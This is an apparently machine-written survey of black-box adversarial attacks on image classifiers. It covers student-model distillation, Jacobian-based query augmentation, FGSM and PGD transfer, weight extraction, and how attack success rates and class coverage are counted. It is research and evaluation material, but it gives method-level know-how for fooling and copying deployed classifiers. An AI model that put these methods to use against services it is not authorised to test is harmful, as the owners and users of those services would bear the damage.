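# Surrogate-model and network-distillation attacks on classifiers: success rates, coverage gaps and use as baselines

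## What a surrogate attack is and how its success is counted

A surrogate attack is a way to fool a classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker takes a surrogate, a model they can inspect, finds small changes to inputs that make it err, and submits the changed inputs to the target classifier. Attackers often train the surrogate themselves by sending inputs to the target, collecting its answers and training a second network to reproduce them. This kind of copying is called distillation, and researchers developed it to shrink large models. Reported success rates vary widely, even within one study. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that more than 94% of the inputs made to fool one logistic regression also fooled another, while as few as 0.82% of the inputs made on a different kind of model fooled a neural network. The variation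 comes partly from the models and the size of the changes and, across the literature, partly from studies using different denominators for their percentages.

### Inputs, budgets and access

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a heart trace, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The label is the class with the highest probability. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The classifier under attack is called the target.

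The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common rule, the max norm, no single pixel may change by more than ε. Other rules limit the Euclidean length of the whole change or the number of pixels altered. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates its attack with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, allows 16/255, or sixteen brightness levels per pixel. Success rates at such different budgets are not comparable, and even a careful study can fail to equalise the budgets. Papernot and colleagues tuned most of their attacks to the same average total change, 11.5% on their scale, but they could not tune their decision-tree attack this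 way, and its average change was 1.05%.

The attacker's access to the target matters as much as the budget. With white-box access, the attacker sees the target's architecture, parameters and gradients, and can run a gradient attack on it directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs, either scores or bare labels, and can either query the target with one candidate after another (a query attack) or craft the input on a surrogate. Wang and colleagues reserve "transfer-based" for attacks that need no contact with the target while crafting the input. An attack that uses a distilled student does not quite fit that description, because training the student requires querying the target, but after training it needs no more queries until the final test.

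An untargeted attack succeeds when the target classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives a specific wrong label chosen in advance.

### Three gradient attacks

Nearly all surrogate attacks borrow a white-box method and run it on the surrogate. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. An attacker holds the parameters still and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does it in one step:

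$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the input, y its true label, θ the parameters and L the loss. The attacker uses the gradient to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. This crude step works because many small changes add up when the input has many dimensions. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the method raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the targeted version, in which the attacker computes the step on the loss for the desired class and subtracts it to lower that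 loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls the input back inside the budget. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with S the set of allowed perturbations, η the step size and Π the projection:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

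"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" restarted projected gradient descent (PGD) from up to 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is the main empirical reason for treating PGD as a fair measure of what any attack using gradients alone can achieve. The paper acknowledges that this is not a proof, since isolated points with higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely land.

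The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input that yields a chosen wrong class. It works on the logits instead of the probabilities, and *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that this lets the attacker balance success against the size of the change.

### Distillation

These attacks all need a gradient, which a black-box target does not provide, so the attacker trains a student network to imitate the target and uses the student's gradient instead. The standard way to train the student comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which aimed to compress a large model, the teacher, into a small one; in a surrogate attack, the target is the teacher.

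The method rests on the softmax, the function that turns logits z into probabilities q, with an extra parameter T called the temperature:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T flattens the distribution. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a teacher's probabilities for three classes change from 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 at T = 1 to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14 at T = 3. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the second and third classes is now large enough to influence training.

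The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\sum_j y_j \log \sigma_j(z_s)\; -\;(1-\alpha)\,T^2\sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\tfrac{z_t}{T}\right)\log \sigma_j\!\left(\tfrac{z_s}{T}\right)$$

where σ is the softmax at T = 1, and z<sub>s</sub> and z<sub>t</sub> are the logits of student and teacher. The term with α rewards the student for the true label y; the term with 1 − α rewards it for matching the teacher's softened probabilities. The factor T² is there because softening shrinks the gradients by roughly that amount. At very high temperatures the imitation term comes down to matching the logits themselves. Someone compressing a model is glad of the true labels. An attacker has reason to set α to zero, since true labels pull the student away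 from the target in the very places where the target is wrong.

Hinton and colleagues showed how much information the small probabilities in a network's output carry. On the MNIST test set, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single bias parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

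Most of this disappears when the target reveals only labels. A label amounts to a probability of one for a single class and zero for the rest, and changing the temperature can't soften it, so the imitation term becomes ordinary training on the target's answers. The student no longer learns which classes the target treats as similar, and it has less information about which inputs are near a boundary. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out that an image with high probabilities for several classes probably lies near the boundary between them. An adversarial input is one that has been pushed across such a boundary, so an attacker with only labels has to use more queries to find it. That can still work to a degree. Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes on labels alone and matched several kinds of target on more than 80% of inputs.

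*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access to a classifier's output: the top label, the top label with its score, the scores of the top k classes, all scores, and all logits. An attacker who has all the scores has little need for the logits, because raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. Rounding the scores hinders the attacker more. In one of Hinton's examples, the informative probabilities for a handwritten 2 are one in a million and one in a billion, which a service that reports two decimals would round to zero.

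### The recipe, and three things that resemble it

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gave the attack its usual form. With small variations it runs as follows.

1. Gather inputs and query the target on them, recording whatever it returns. The inputs may be real data or synthetic.
2. Train a student on the recorded pairs.
3. If the query allowance permits, generate further inputs, query the target again and retrain.
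4. Run FGSM, PGD or another gradient attack on the student, within the budget.
5. Submit the results to the target and count how many it gets wrong.

The count in step 5 measures transfer, which is how often an adversarial input made on one model also fools another. In machine learning, "knowledge transfer" also means passing on what a model has learned. Step 2 relies on knowledge transfer, but a student can learn much of what the target has learned even if adversarial inputs made on the student don't fool the target.

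With a ready-made surrogate, the attacker skips the first three steps and attacks an existing model for the same task. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues craft every adversarial image on one standard network, ResNet-50, unless they state otherwise, and test it on others. Any resemblance between surrogate and target comes from their shared task and similar data. A poor result from a ready-made surrogate is therefore weak evidence about how a student would have done, although many papers call both "surrogates".

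Defensive distillation is a defense, not a way to steal a model. The defender retrains a network on class probabilities instead of hard labels to make it harder to attack. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that this enlarges the inputs to the softmax, which makes standard attacks fail but does not make the network safe.

An attack can also be distilled by training a generator on perturbations that a slower attack has already found. The generator takes an input and returns a perturbed version. It learns how to perturb inputs, but not necessarily how the target classifies them. A gradient adversarial transformation network (GATN) is a generator that takes both an input and its gradient. It can be used with a student, in which case a failure may come from either the student or the generator.

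### Fidelity and accuracy

A student can be good at its task and a bad copy, or the reverse. Accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the target, right or wrong:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\text{student}(x_i) = \text{target}(x_i)\}$$

Accuracy and fidelity conflict when the target is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call perfect fidelity on every possible input "functional equivalence", and they argue that higher fidelity makes more adversarial inputs transfer. Higher fidelity also takes more queries. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines a successful copy as one that reaches a stated fidelity within a stated number of queries.

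High fidelity can result from high accuracy rather than copying. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models whose accuracies are 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. As a control, they distilled a second student from a different teacher and found that, in many cases, it agreed with the first teacher nearly as often as the first student did.

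They also found fidelity surprisingly hard to get. With a small network on MNIST, students agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a student with exactly the teacher's architecture stayed below 80%. The best agreement they got by varying the training images was 86%, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. More data did not solve the problem, and the student often failed to match the teacher even on the images it trained on. In one simplified test, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Starting the student from weights close to the teacher's own did work, but a black-box attacker does not have those weights. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) still describes agreement between student and teacher as often lower than expected.

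These figures understate the attacker's problem because they come from natural images, while the attack uses perturbed ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on a target's labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, assuming the attacker had the target's own training set. Fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial images and 60.2% on random noise. They made the adversarial images on the target, so the 67.1% measures how often students share the target's errors, whereas a surrogate attack needs images made on the student to fool the target. Still, fidelity on clean test data is a poor guide to agreement on perturbed inputs. Agreement also isn't quite the same as success. In an untargeted attack, student and target may give the same perturbed image different wrong labels, which still counts as a success.

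### What to divide by

A surrogate attack has to succeed twice. The perturbation must fool the student, and then it must transfer. Take as eligible only the inputs that the target classified correctly to begin with, and count only the examples that fooled the student. Then

$$\frac{\text{both fooled}}{\text{eligible}} = \frac{\text{student fooled}}{\text{eligible}} \times \frac{\text{both fooled}}{\text{student fooled}}$$

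In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the iterative form of FGSM, a close relative of PGD, fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on 99.6% of the time. The same attack fooled a vision transformer, a network of quite different design, only 7.5% of the time. Since it almost always succeeded on the surrogate, nearly all of the loss came from poor transfer. Plain FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but did better on the transformer, at 11.9%. Tuning an attack to succeed on the surrogate may therefore not help it succeed on the target.

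The identity leaves out perturbed inputs that fool the target but not the student. Plain FGSM produced some inputs of this kind, since its perturbed images fooled another network, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time and the model they were made for only 49.2% of the time. Whether these inputs count depends on the rules of the attack, because an attacker who submits only the inputs that fooled the student never finds them.

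Suppose a test set has 100 inputs in ten classes, and the target classifies 90 of them correctly. The attack fools the student on 81 of these 90, and 27 of those 81 altered inputs also fool the target. A paper could report at least four different figures from this experiment as its main result.

| Denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 27 of 100 | 27% |
| Inputs the target had classified correctly | 27 of 90 | 30% |
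| Inputs that fooled the student | 27 of 81 | 33% |
| All inputs, with the target's 10 existing errors added to the hits | 37 of 100 | 37% |

The 30% is the product of 90% success on the student and 33% transfer. It is the better figure for most purposes because it includes only errors the attack caused and reflects failures at both stages. It is close to the 33% transfer rate because the student was easy to fool. If the attack had fooled the student on only 30 inputs, and the target on the same 27 as before, the transfer rate would be 90% and the success rate would still be 30%.

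Published definitions differ along these lines. Papernot and colleagues measure transfer as the share of examples produced to fool a source model that a target model misclassifies. For most of their attacks, they tuned the settings until nearly every example fooled the source, so dividing by all examples or only by those that fooled the source gives almost the same rate. Their formal definition instead counts whether the target's predicted label changed, regardless of the true label. Goodfellow and colleagues report error rates on perturbed test images, which include errors the classifiers already made on the unperturbed images. Their digit classifiers were accurate, so those errors hardly affect the rates.

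They can matter a good deal on harder data. Wang and colleagues define the success rate as the share of adversarial images that the target mislabels. On one of their defended networks, which was trained on adversarial examples, the rates are 40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for its iterative form and 40.6% for a version with momentum. On the undefended VGG-16, the same three attacks score 54.6%, 36.5% and 57.9%. The defended network's rates differ by less than one point, while VGG-16's differ by more than 20. The defended network's rates therefore look like a floor, probably because it already misclassified many of the clean images, though the table alone cannot confirm this.

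### Coverage

A single rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread across classes. If each of the ten classes has nine eligible inputs, the 27 hits might be nine from one class, eight, six and four from three others, and none from the remaining six. The success rate is still 30%, but the attack is close to reliable on one class and has never succeeded on more than half of them. This is a coverage gap, and three counts can reveal it.

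Coverage by input is the share of eligible inputs for which the attack found at least one working example. With one attempt per input, it equals the success rate. With several random restarts or several students, it can only rise, so it should be reported with the number of attempts. Coverage by class is the number of classes with at least one working example, four of ten in this case. Class here means the true class of the original input. For a targeted attack, one can also list the wrong labels the attacker reached, which may be very different from the list of true classes covered. Coverage by dataset is the number of datasets on which the attack worked at all, or worked above a stated threshold. An average over datasets can hide those on which the attack never worked, just as the 30% figure hides six classes with no working examples.

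A success rate of zero is weak evidence when the class is small. If inputs behave independently, an attack that works on 28% of a class would still fail on all nine inputs tested about one time in twenty. The stage at which the attack failed also matters. If the attack found no perturbation within the budget that fooled the student on a class, there was nothing to transfer, and a stronger attack on the same student might succeed. If every perturbation fooled the student but none fooled the target, a stronger attack on that student may not help, and the student is more likely to be the cause.

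## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

An attack can perform poorly because its student model was trained with too few queries, unrealistic images, an unsuitable architecture, or only labels when probabilities would have helped. Researchers who train the target themselves can separate these causes by changing one thing about the student at a time and measuring how closely it copies the target. Their experiments mostly use small images of digits, house numbers, traffic signs and everyday objects.

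### Growing a training set from a hundred images

The attacker must first choose which inputs to send to the target. Random noise is the easiest to produce, but *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that students trained on the target's outputs for noise failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's usual inputs. The researchers therefore started with a small seed set of real images and generated new ones from them, a method they called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation.

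The Jacobian is a table of slopes. It gives, for every pixel and every class, how much the student's score for that class would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. One round of the method goes like this:

1. Query the target for a label on every image that does not have one yet.
2. Train the student from scratch on all the labelled images.
3. For each image, take the row of the Jacobian that belongs to the target's label, and keep only the signs.
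4. Move every pixel by a small step λ in the direction of its sign, and add the new image to the set alongside the old one.

In symbols, with S<sub>ρ</sub> the set after ρ rounds, J<sub>F</sub> the student's Jacobian and Õ(x) the target's label for x:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\,\}$$

This is close to running FGSM on the student, except that the attacker uses the result as the next query. A positive λ raises the student's score for the label the target just returned, moving the image deeper into the region where the student predicts that class. If the target then returns a different label, the student has mislabelled the new image. A negative λ moves the image towards the student's boundary. The researchers found that switching the sign every few rounds gave better copies. They suspect that repeated steps in one direction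 push pixels past pure black or white, where clipping cancels the step. Switching also puts more queries near the student's boundaries, which may explain part of the gain.

Every image yields one new image, so the set doubles each round, and n seeds cost n·2<sup>ρ</sup> queries after ρ rounds. A hundred seeds become 800 images after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. Reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items from a long list, stops this growth. The set doubles for the first σ rounds as before, and from then on the attacker augments only κ randomly chosen images per round. The total becomes

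$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds require 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries. The attacker draws the κ images in one pass through the list. The first κ images form the initial sample, and after that the i-th image replaces a random image in the sample with probability κ/i. This gives every image the same chance of selection.

### Digits and traffic signs

In a laboratory test, the researchers trained a target classifier on MNIST digits and gave nine student models with different architectures 150 seed images each. After six rounds, the students classified between 69% and 83% of the test digits correctly. Between 43.48% and 75.74% of the images then generated using FGSM with ε = 0.4 fooled the target, depending on the student. The best student had the same architecture as the target. Removing all the convolutional layers, which scan an image with small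 filters and suit pictures well, hurt performance most.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* concludes from this that architecture has a limited effect, but a 32-point range gives that conclusion weak support. The conclusion holds up better at still larger budgets, where the students with other architectures levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%, but even ε = 0.4 lets every pixel move 40% of the way from black to white. The step size λ shows the same pattern. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 roughly halved transfer at ε = 0.25, from 22.35% to 10.82%, but lowered it by only three points at ε = 0.5, from 85.22% to 82.07%. More rounds of training raised transfer by three to nine points at budgets up to 0.3 and gave no useful gain above that. Because differences between students are harder to see at large budgets, a study meant to rank students should test them at a small one.

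The second attack in the paper changes a few pixels a lot. It ranks pixels by how much each would raise the score of a chosen class while lowering the others, and changes them in that order. Averaged over the students, 14.70% of its images transferred when it could change 7.14% of the pixels, and 55.53% when it could change 28.57%. At the same total change, it did about as well as FGSM.

The traffic-sign target was a network trained on 35,000 small colour photographs of 43 types of German sign. Two students started from 1,000 seed images and reached 71.42% accuracy, and a third started from 500 and reached 60.12%. With ε = 0.3, FGSM fooled the students on at least 98.98% of images and the target on 64.24% to 69.03%, so nearly all the failures against the target were images that fooled a student but did not transfer.

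The least accurate of the three students trained on signs did as well as the others or better, which suggests to the researchers that a student's accuracy is not strongly correlated with its usefulness. Three students with different architectures are weak evidence for this, and their nine students trained on digits suggest the opposite, with a correlation of about 0.88 between accuracy and transfer. Architecture probably explains some of that correlation, since a student without convolutional layers is worse at both. But when the target is accurate, a student's accuracy is a rough measure of its fidelity, and the digit students that copied the target better were clearly better surrogates.

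### Other kinds of classifier

Neither the target nor the surrogate has to be a neural network. Papernot and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on MNIST: a neural network; logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of pixels per class; a support vector machine (SVM), which places its boundaries as far as possible from the training examples; a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests; and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training images. They used each one to make adversarial images, which they tested on the other four. At this stage, every surrogate was trained on the same 50,000 images as the targets.

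Images made to fool the logistic regression model also fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the decision tree 87.42% of the time. The decision tree was the easiest target overall, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the images were made to fool. The neural network was the hardest, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models misclassified up to 44.14% of the images. The lowest figures may be low partly because the decision-tree attack changed the images much less than the other attacks did.

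Papernot and colleagues then trained students to copy each kind of target, starting from 100 seeds and using only the target's labels. The table gives the percentage of test digits on which student and target agreed. "Alternating" means the step λ switches sign.

| Student | Neural network | Logistic regression | SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, fixed step | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
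| Neural network, alternating | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Neural network, alternating, with reservoir | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression, fixed step | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
| Logistic regression, alternating | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, alternating, with reservoir | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

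Alternating the step adds 11 points when one network copies another. Reservoir sampling loses about half of that gain but needs far fewer queries. The researchers say that the two refinements together still beat the original method. With neural-network students, they do so on three targets but do worse than the original on the SVM (77.22% against 79.68%) and the decision tree (48.62% against 62.75%).

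Student models copied the decision tree less accurately than any other target, perhaps because its output jumps where a neural network's changes smoothly. The tree was still the easiest target to fool with adversarial images made using other models, so a target can be vulnerable even when students copy it poorly.

SVMs show the reverse. Adversarial images made on an SVM transferred well to other models, but SVM students matched the neural network on only 11.98% of digits and the logistic regression on 11.97%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. They reached 79.80% only when the target was also an SVM. A good ready-made surrogate can therefore fail to learn from queries, at least with the query method that Papernot and colleagues devised for SVMs. They used the other two kinds of student for their attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

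### Training on probabilities

Those students saw only labels, which leave out the small probabilities a model assigns to other classes. These probabilities are sometimes called dark knowledge, and Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, tested how they affect a surrogate. They trained surrogates on a teacher's class probabilities instead of the true labels. They also used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, and took the teacher's probabilities for the composite image. The teacher was a separate pretrained model and never the target, so the experiment isolates the effect of the probabilities from the effect of copying a particular target. For the same reason, it is not a student attack in the strict sense.

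On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, FGSM with an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate fooled a DenseNet-121 target on 73.0% of images. Training the surrogate on the teacher's probabilities raised this only to 74.1%, but adding CutMix raised it to 90.7%. The largest gain, from 45.2% to 72.2%, came with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and ResNet-18 as the target. Probabilities alone helped little because the teacher was almost certain about nearly every training image, so its probabilities were nearly the same as plain labels. CutMix combines parts of different images, such as a cat and a truck, and the teacher's probabilities for these mixed images are more informative.

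CutMix lowers attack success when the surrogate is trained without a teacher. Using photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues ran a strong iterative attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 and fooled Inception-v3 on 81.7% of images. The rate fell to 74.0% when the ResNet-18 was trained on CutMix composites with the usual labels, which state how much of each image is present, and rose to 92.4% when the teacher's probabilities replaced those labels. They also tried mixing true labels into the teacher's probabilities, but average success was highest with none. This gives some support for leaving true labels out of the distillation loss even when, as here, the target plays no part in the training.

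The choice of teacher also made a large difference. Against a defended version of Inception-ResNet, attacks succeeded 44.1% of the time with an ordinary DenseNet-121 surrogate, 63.0% with one taught by another DenseNet-121, and 80.9% with one taught by a ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues do not establish what makes a good teacher. Their result makes every student attack that uses probabilities harder to interpret, because some of a student's success may come from learning from soft probabilities of any kind rather than from copying the target. A useful control would be to attack the same target with two students, one taught by the target and one taught by another model of similar accuracy.

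Jagielski and colleagues ran a similar control for fidelity, or agreement with the target. Their target was a large network trained on a billion Instagram images and used to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 student trained on the target's outputs for about 130,000 images reached 84.18% top-five fidelity. The same network trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels for those images reached 82.95%. Most of the agreement therefore came from learning the same task, and copying the target added only about one percentage point. A student given only the target's five largest probabilities did no worse, at 84.52%, so a service gains little protection by withholding the other 995.

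### Queries, images and the ceiling on fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues varied the number of queries in experiments on smaller images. The attacker had the target's training images without their labels and had to query the target once for each label. Some students trained only on the images labeled this way. Others used MixMatch, which also trains on the remaining images by guessing their labels. SVHN is a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The figures are percentages of test images on which student and target agreed.

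| Dataset and training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled images only | 53.61 | 73.96 | 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10, MixMatch | 88.79 | 91.39 | 93.99 |
| SVHN, labelled images only | 79.48 | 89.87 | 94.71 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 96.38 | 97.45 | 97.61 |

On both datasets, attackers with a stock of unlabelled images did better with 250 queries than attackers without one did with 4,000. Limiting queries therefore protects a target much less against an attacker who has plenty of realistic images.

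The upper limit on fidelity is less clear than the literature suggests. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) gives 93.4% as the highest fidelity a copy reached when the attacker had all the training data and settings. That figure comes from Jagielski and colleagues' experiment on clothing images, where the target was about 90% accurate. The MixMatch students reached higher fidelity on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Jagielski's team also gave the clothing student the same random starting weights and order of training images as the target. This raised fidelity only to 93.7% on ordinary test images, but from 67.1% to 73.6% on adversarial images.

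The type of image matters as well as the number. In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) distilled targets to get a copy they could inspect and harden against attack without seeing the original's parameters. They trained the student to match the target's logits, using up to 20 million queries. With CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-50 target was 93.56% accurate and its student 92.87%. When the target and student were each trained on a different half of the training set, the gap was still less than one percentage point (90.27% and 89.38%). When the student learned from CIFAR-10.1, a set collected later to resemble CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell to 87.90%, against the target's 93.56%. They attribute this to the shift in the kind of image, though CIFAR-10.1 is also much smaller.

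Li and colleagues report these results as the student's accuracy divided by the target's, a ratio that fell from 99.26% to 93.95%. This ratio does not measure fidelity, the share of images on which the two models agree, and in two of their other tests it exceeded 100%, which an agreement rate cannot do. The accuracies imply only that the student and its ResNet-50 target agreed on between 86.43% and 99.31% of test images without the shift, and between 81.46% and 94.34% with it. Agreement probably fell, but these figures do not establish by how much.

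An attacker can avoid the ceiling by recovering the target's weights instead of training a student, because any attack that works on an exact copy also works on the target. Jagielski and colleagues did this for networks with a single hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of such a network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease is where one unit switches on or off. The attacker queries points along a straight line until the slope changes, then compares the slopes on either side to obtain that unit's incoming weights up to their sign. After repeating this for every unit and determining the signs, the attacker solves for the output layer with algebra.

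The method requires raw logits at 64-bit precision and covers only this one simple design. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that every method needs an impractical number of queries on some networks. They construct networks of width 3k that behave unusually on a tiny fraction of inputs. Finding those inputs takes on the order of p<sup>k</sup> queries, where p is the number of values a pixel can take. For 8-bit images and k = 10, that is about 10<sup>24</sup> queries. These are worst cases built for the proof, and an attacker who wants adversarial images has little reason to care about so few inputs.

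### Students trained without real images

Everything so far assumes that the attacker has at least some real images. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, dropped that assumption by training a second network, a generator, to invent the queries. The generator G turns random noise z and a class number n into an image, the target T labels the image, and the student D learns from the answer. The two networks have opposite aims. The student's training reduces the distance d between its output and the target's, and the generator's training looks for images on which that distance is still large. The generator minimises

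$$\mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d(T,D)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(D(G(z,n)),\,n\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, and α = 0.2. The first term shrinks as student and target disagree more. The second rewards the generator when the image it made for class n gets the label n. Ideally the target would supply that label, but training the generator requires a gradient through whichever model does the labelling, and the target gives none. Zhou and colleagues therefore used the student's label instead.

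They compared these students with a ready-made surrogate trained on the same real images as the target. The table shows their untargeted success rates in percent, counting only images the target had classified correctly.

| Target and attack | Ready-made surrogate | Student, probabilities | Student, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | 59.72 | 69.76 | 35.74 |
| Digits, iterative FGSM | 85.70 | 96.36 | 64.61 |
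| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 39.10 | 39.63 | 22.65 |
| CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM | 59.18 | 59.71 | 28.42 |

Here the target is the teacher, so this comparison directly measures how much an attacker gains from having the teacher's probabilities instead of only its labels. The gain is large. In all four rows, the attack success rate is 17 to 34 percentage points lower with the label-only student. The gap was smaller for targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where the iterative attack reached 20.22% with probabilities and 15.26% with labels.

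The CIFAR-10 students were very poor classifiers. The one trained on probabilities was right on 25.15% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing. If the target was right on 90%, this student could agree with it on at most 35%. It still fooled the target as often as a ready-made, properly trained surrogate did, which is evidence against the idea that an attack needs a faithful copy. This may be partly because the ready-made surrogate was easy to match, since it and the student were both ResNet-50 networks while the target was a VGG-16. When Zhou and colleagues switched the student to VGG-13, a close relative of the target, the iterative attack succeeded on 93.13% of images. They did not test a ready-made VGG-13 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that success comes from copying and how much from the similar architecture.

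That VGG-13 student also had one of the worst results in the study. With single-step FGSM it fooled the target on only 6.87% of images, even though FGSM made larger changes than the iterative attack. The student's gradient at the original image seems to have been a bad guide, yet following it through many small steps somehow worked. A ResNet-18 student did poorly with both attacks, at 17.97% and 31.70%. Architecture mattered far more here than in the earlier digit experiments, and the ranking of architectures depended on the attack. Small differences deserve little weight, because some entries for what should be the same digit student differ between two of the paper's tables.

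Training a student without real images takes more queries. Zhou and colleagues report a query count only for their attack on a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure, which took about 2 million queries when it used the classifier's probabilities and 20 million when it used only the labels. The earlier students, which started from a hundred real digits, needed a few thousand.

### More classes, and missing ones

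None of these studies varied the number of classes alone, so the evidence comes from comparing datasets that also differ in other ways. Transfer was no worse with 43 traffic-sign classes than with 10 digit classes, and at perturbation budgets (ε) below 0.3, adversarial signs transferred better than adversarial digits. But a colour sign image has 3,072 pixel values and a digit image has 784, so a max-norm attack can change more values in a sign. The researchers had also rescaled the sign images, so the same ε may not produce the same visible change in both datasets.

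Attacks look harder with 1,000 classes. At the same nominal budget, FGSM examples made on the ordinary ResNet-18 of Yang and colleagues fooled two CIFAR-10 targets 70.0% and 73.0% of the time, and three undefended ImageNet targets between 33.8% and 47.3% of the time. However, the ImageNet targets belonged to a different family of networks, and the images were much larger. The fidelity results suggest a simpler reason to expect difficulty with many classes, because the queries are divided among more of them. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 queries (400 per class) gave 87.37% agreement, while on ImageNet, 130,000 queries (130 per class) gave a similar figure only on the more lenient top-five count.

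When queries are scarce, some classes may get almost none. Papernot's team used the first 500 or 1,000 images of the traffic-sign test set as seeds, without balancing them across the 43 signs. Jacobian-based augmentation only alters existing images, so a sign missing from the seeds is unlikely to appear later. A student model trained without examples of a class can't learn that class's boundary, and images from the class may therefore fall in a coverage gap. The published results average over all signs, so they can't confirm this.

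The generator in a data-free attack has a worse form of the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that an ordinary generator may produce only a few classes, and they designed theirs to prevent this with a separate branch for each class and the label term in the loss. But the loss relies on the student to classify the images, and the student's classifications are unreliable early in training. The generator can therefore satisfy the loss while the target gives nearly every image the same few labels. The number of branches also grows from ten for CIFAR-10 to a thousand for ImageNet, and they tested the design only on ten-class problems.

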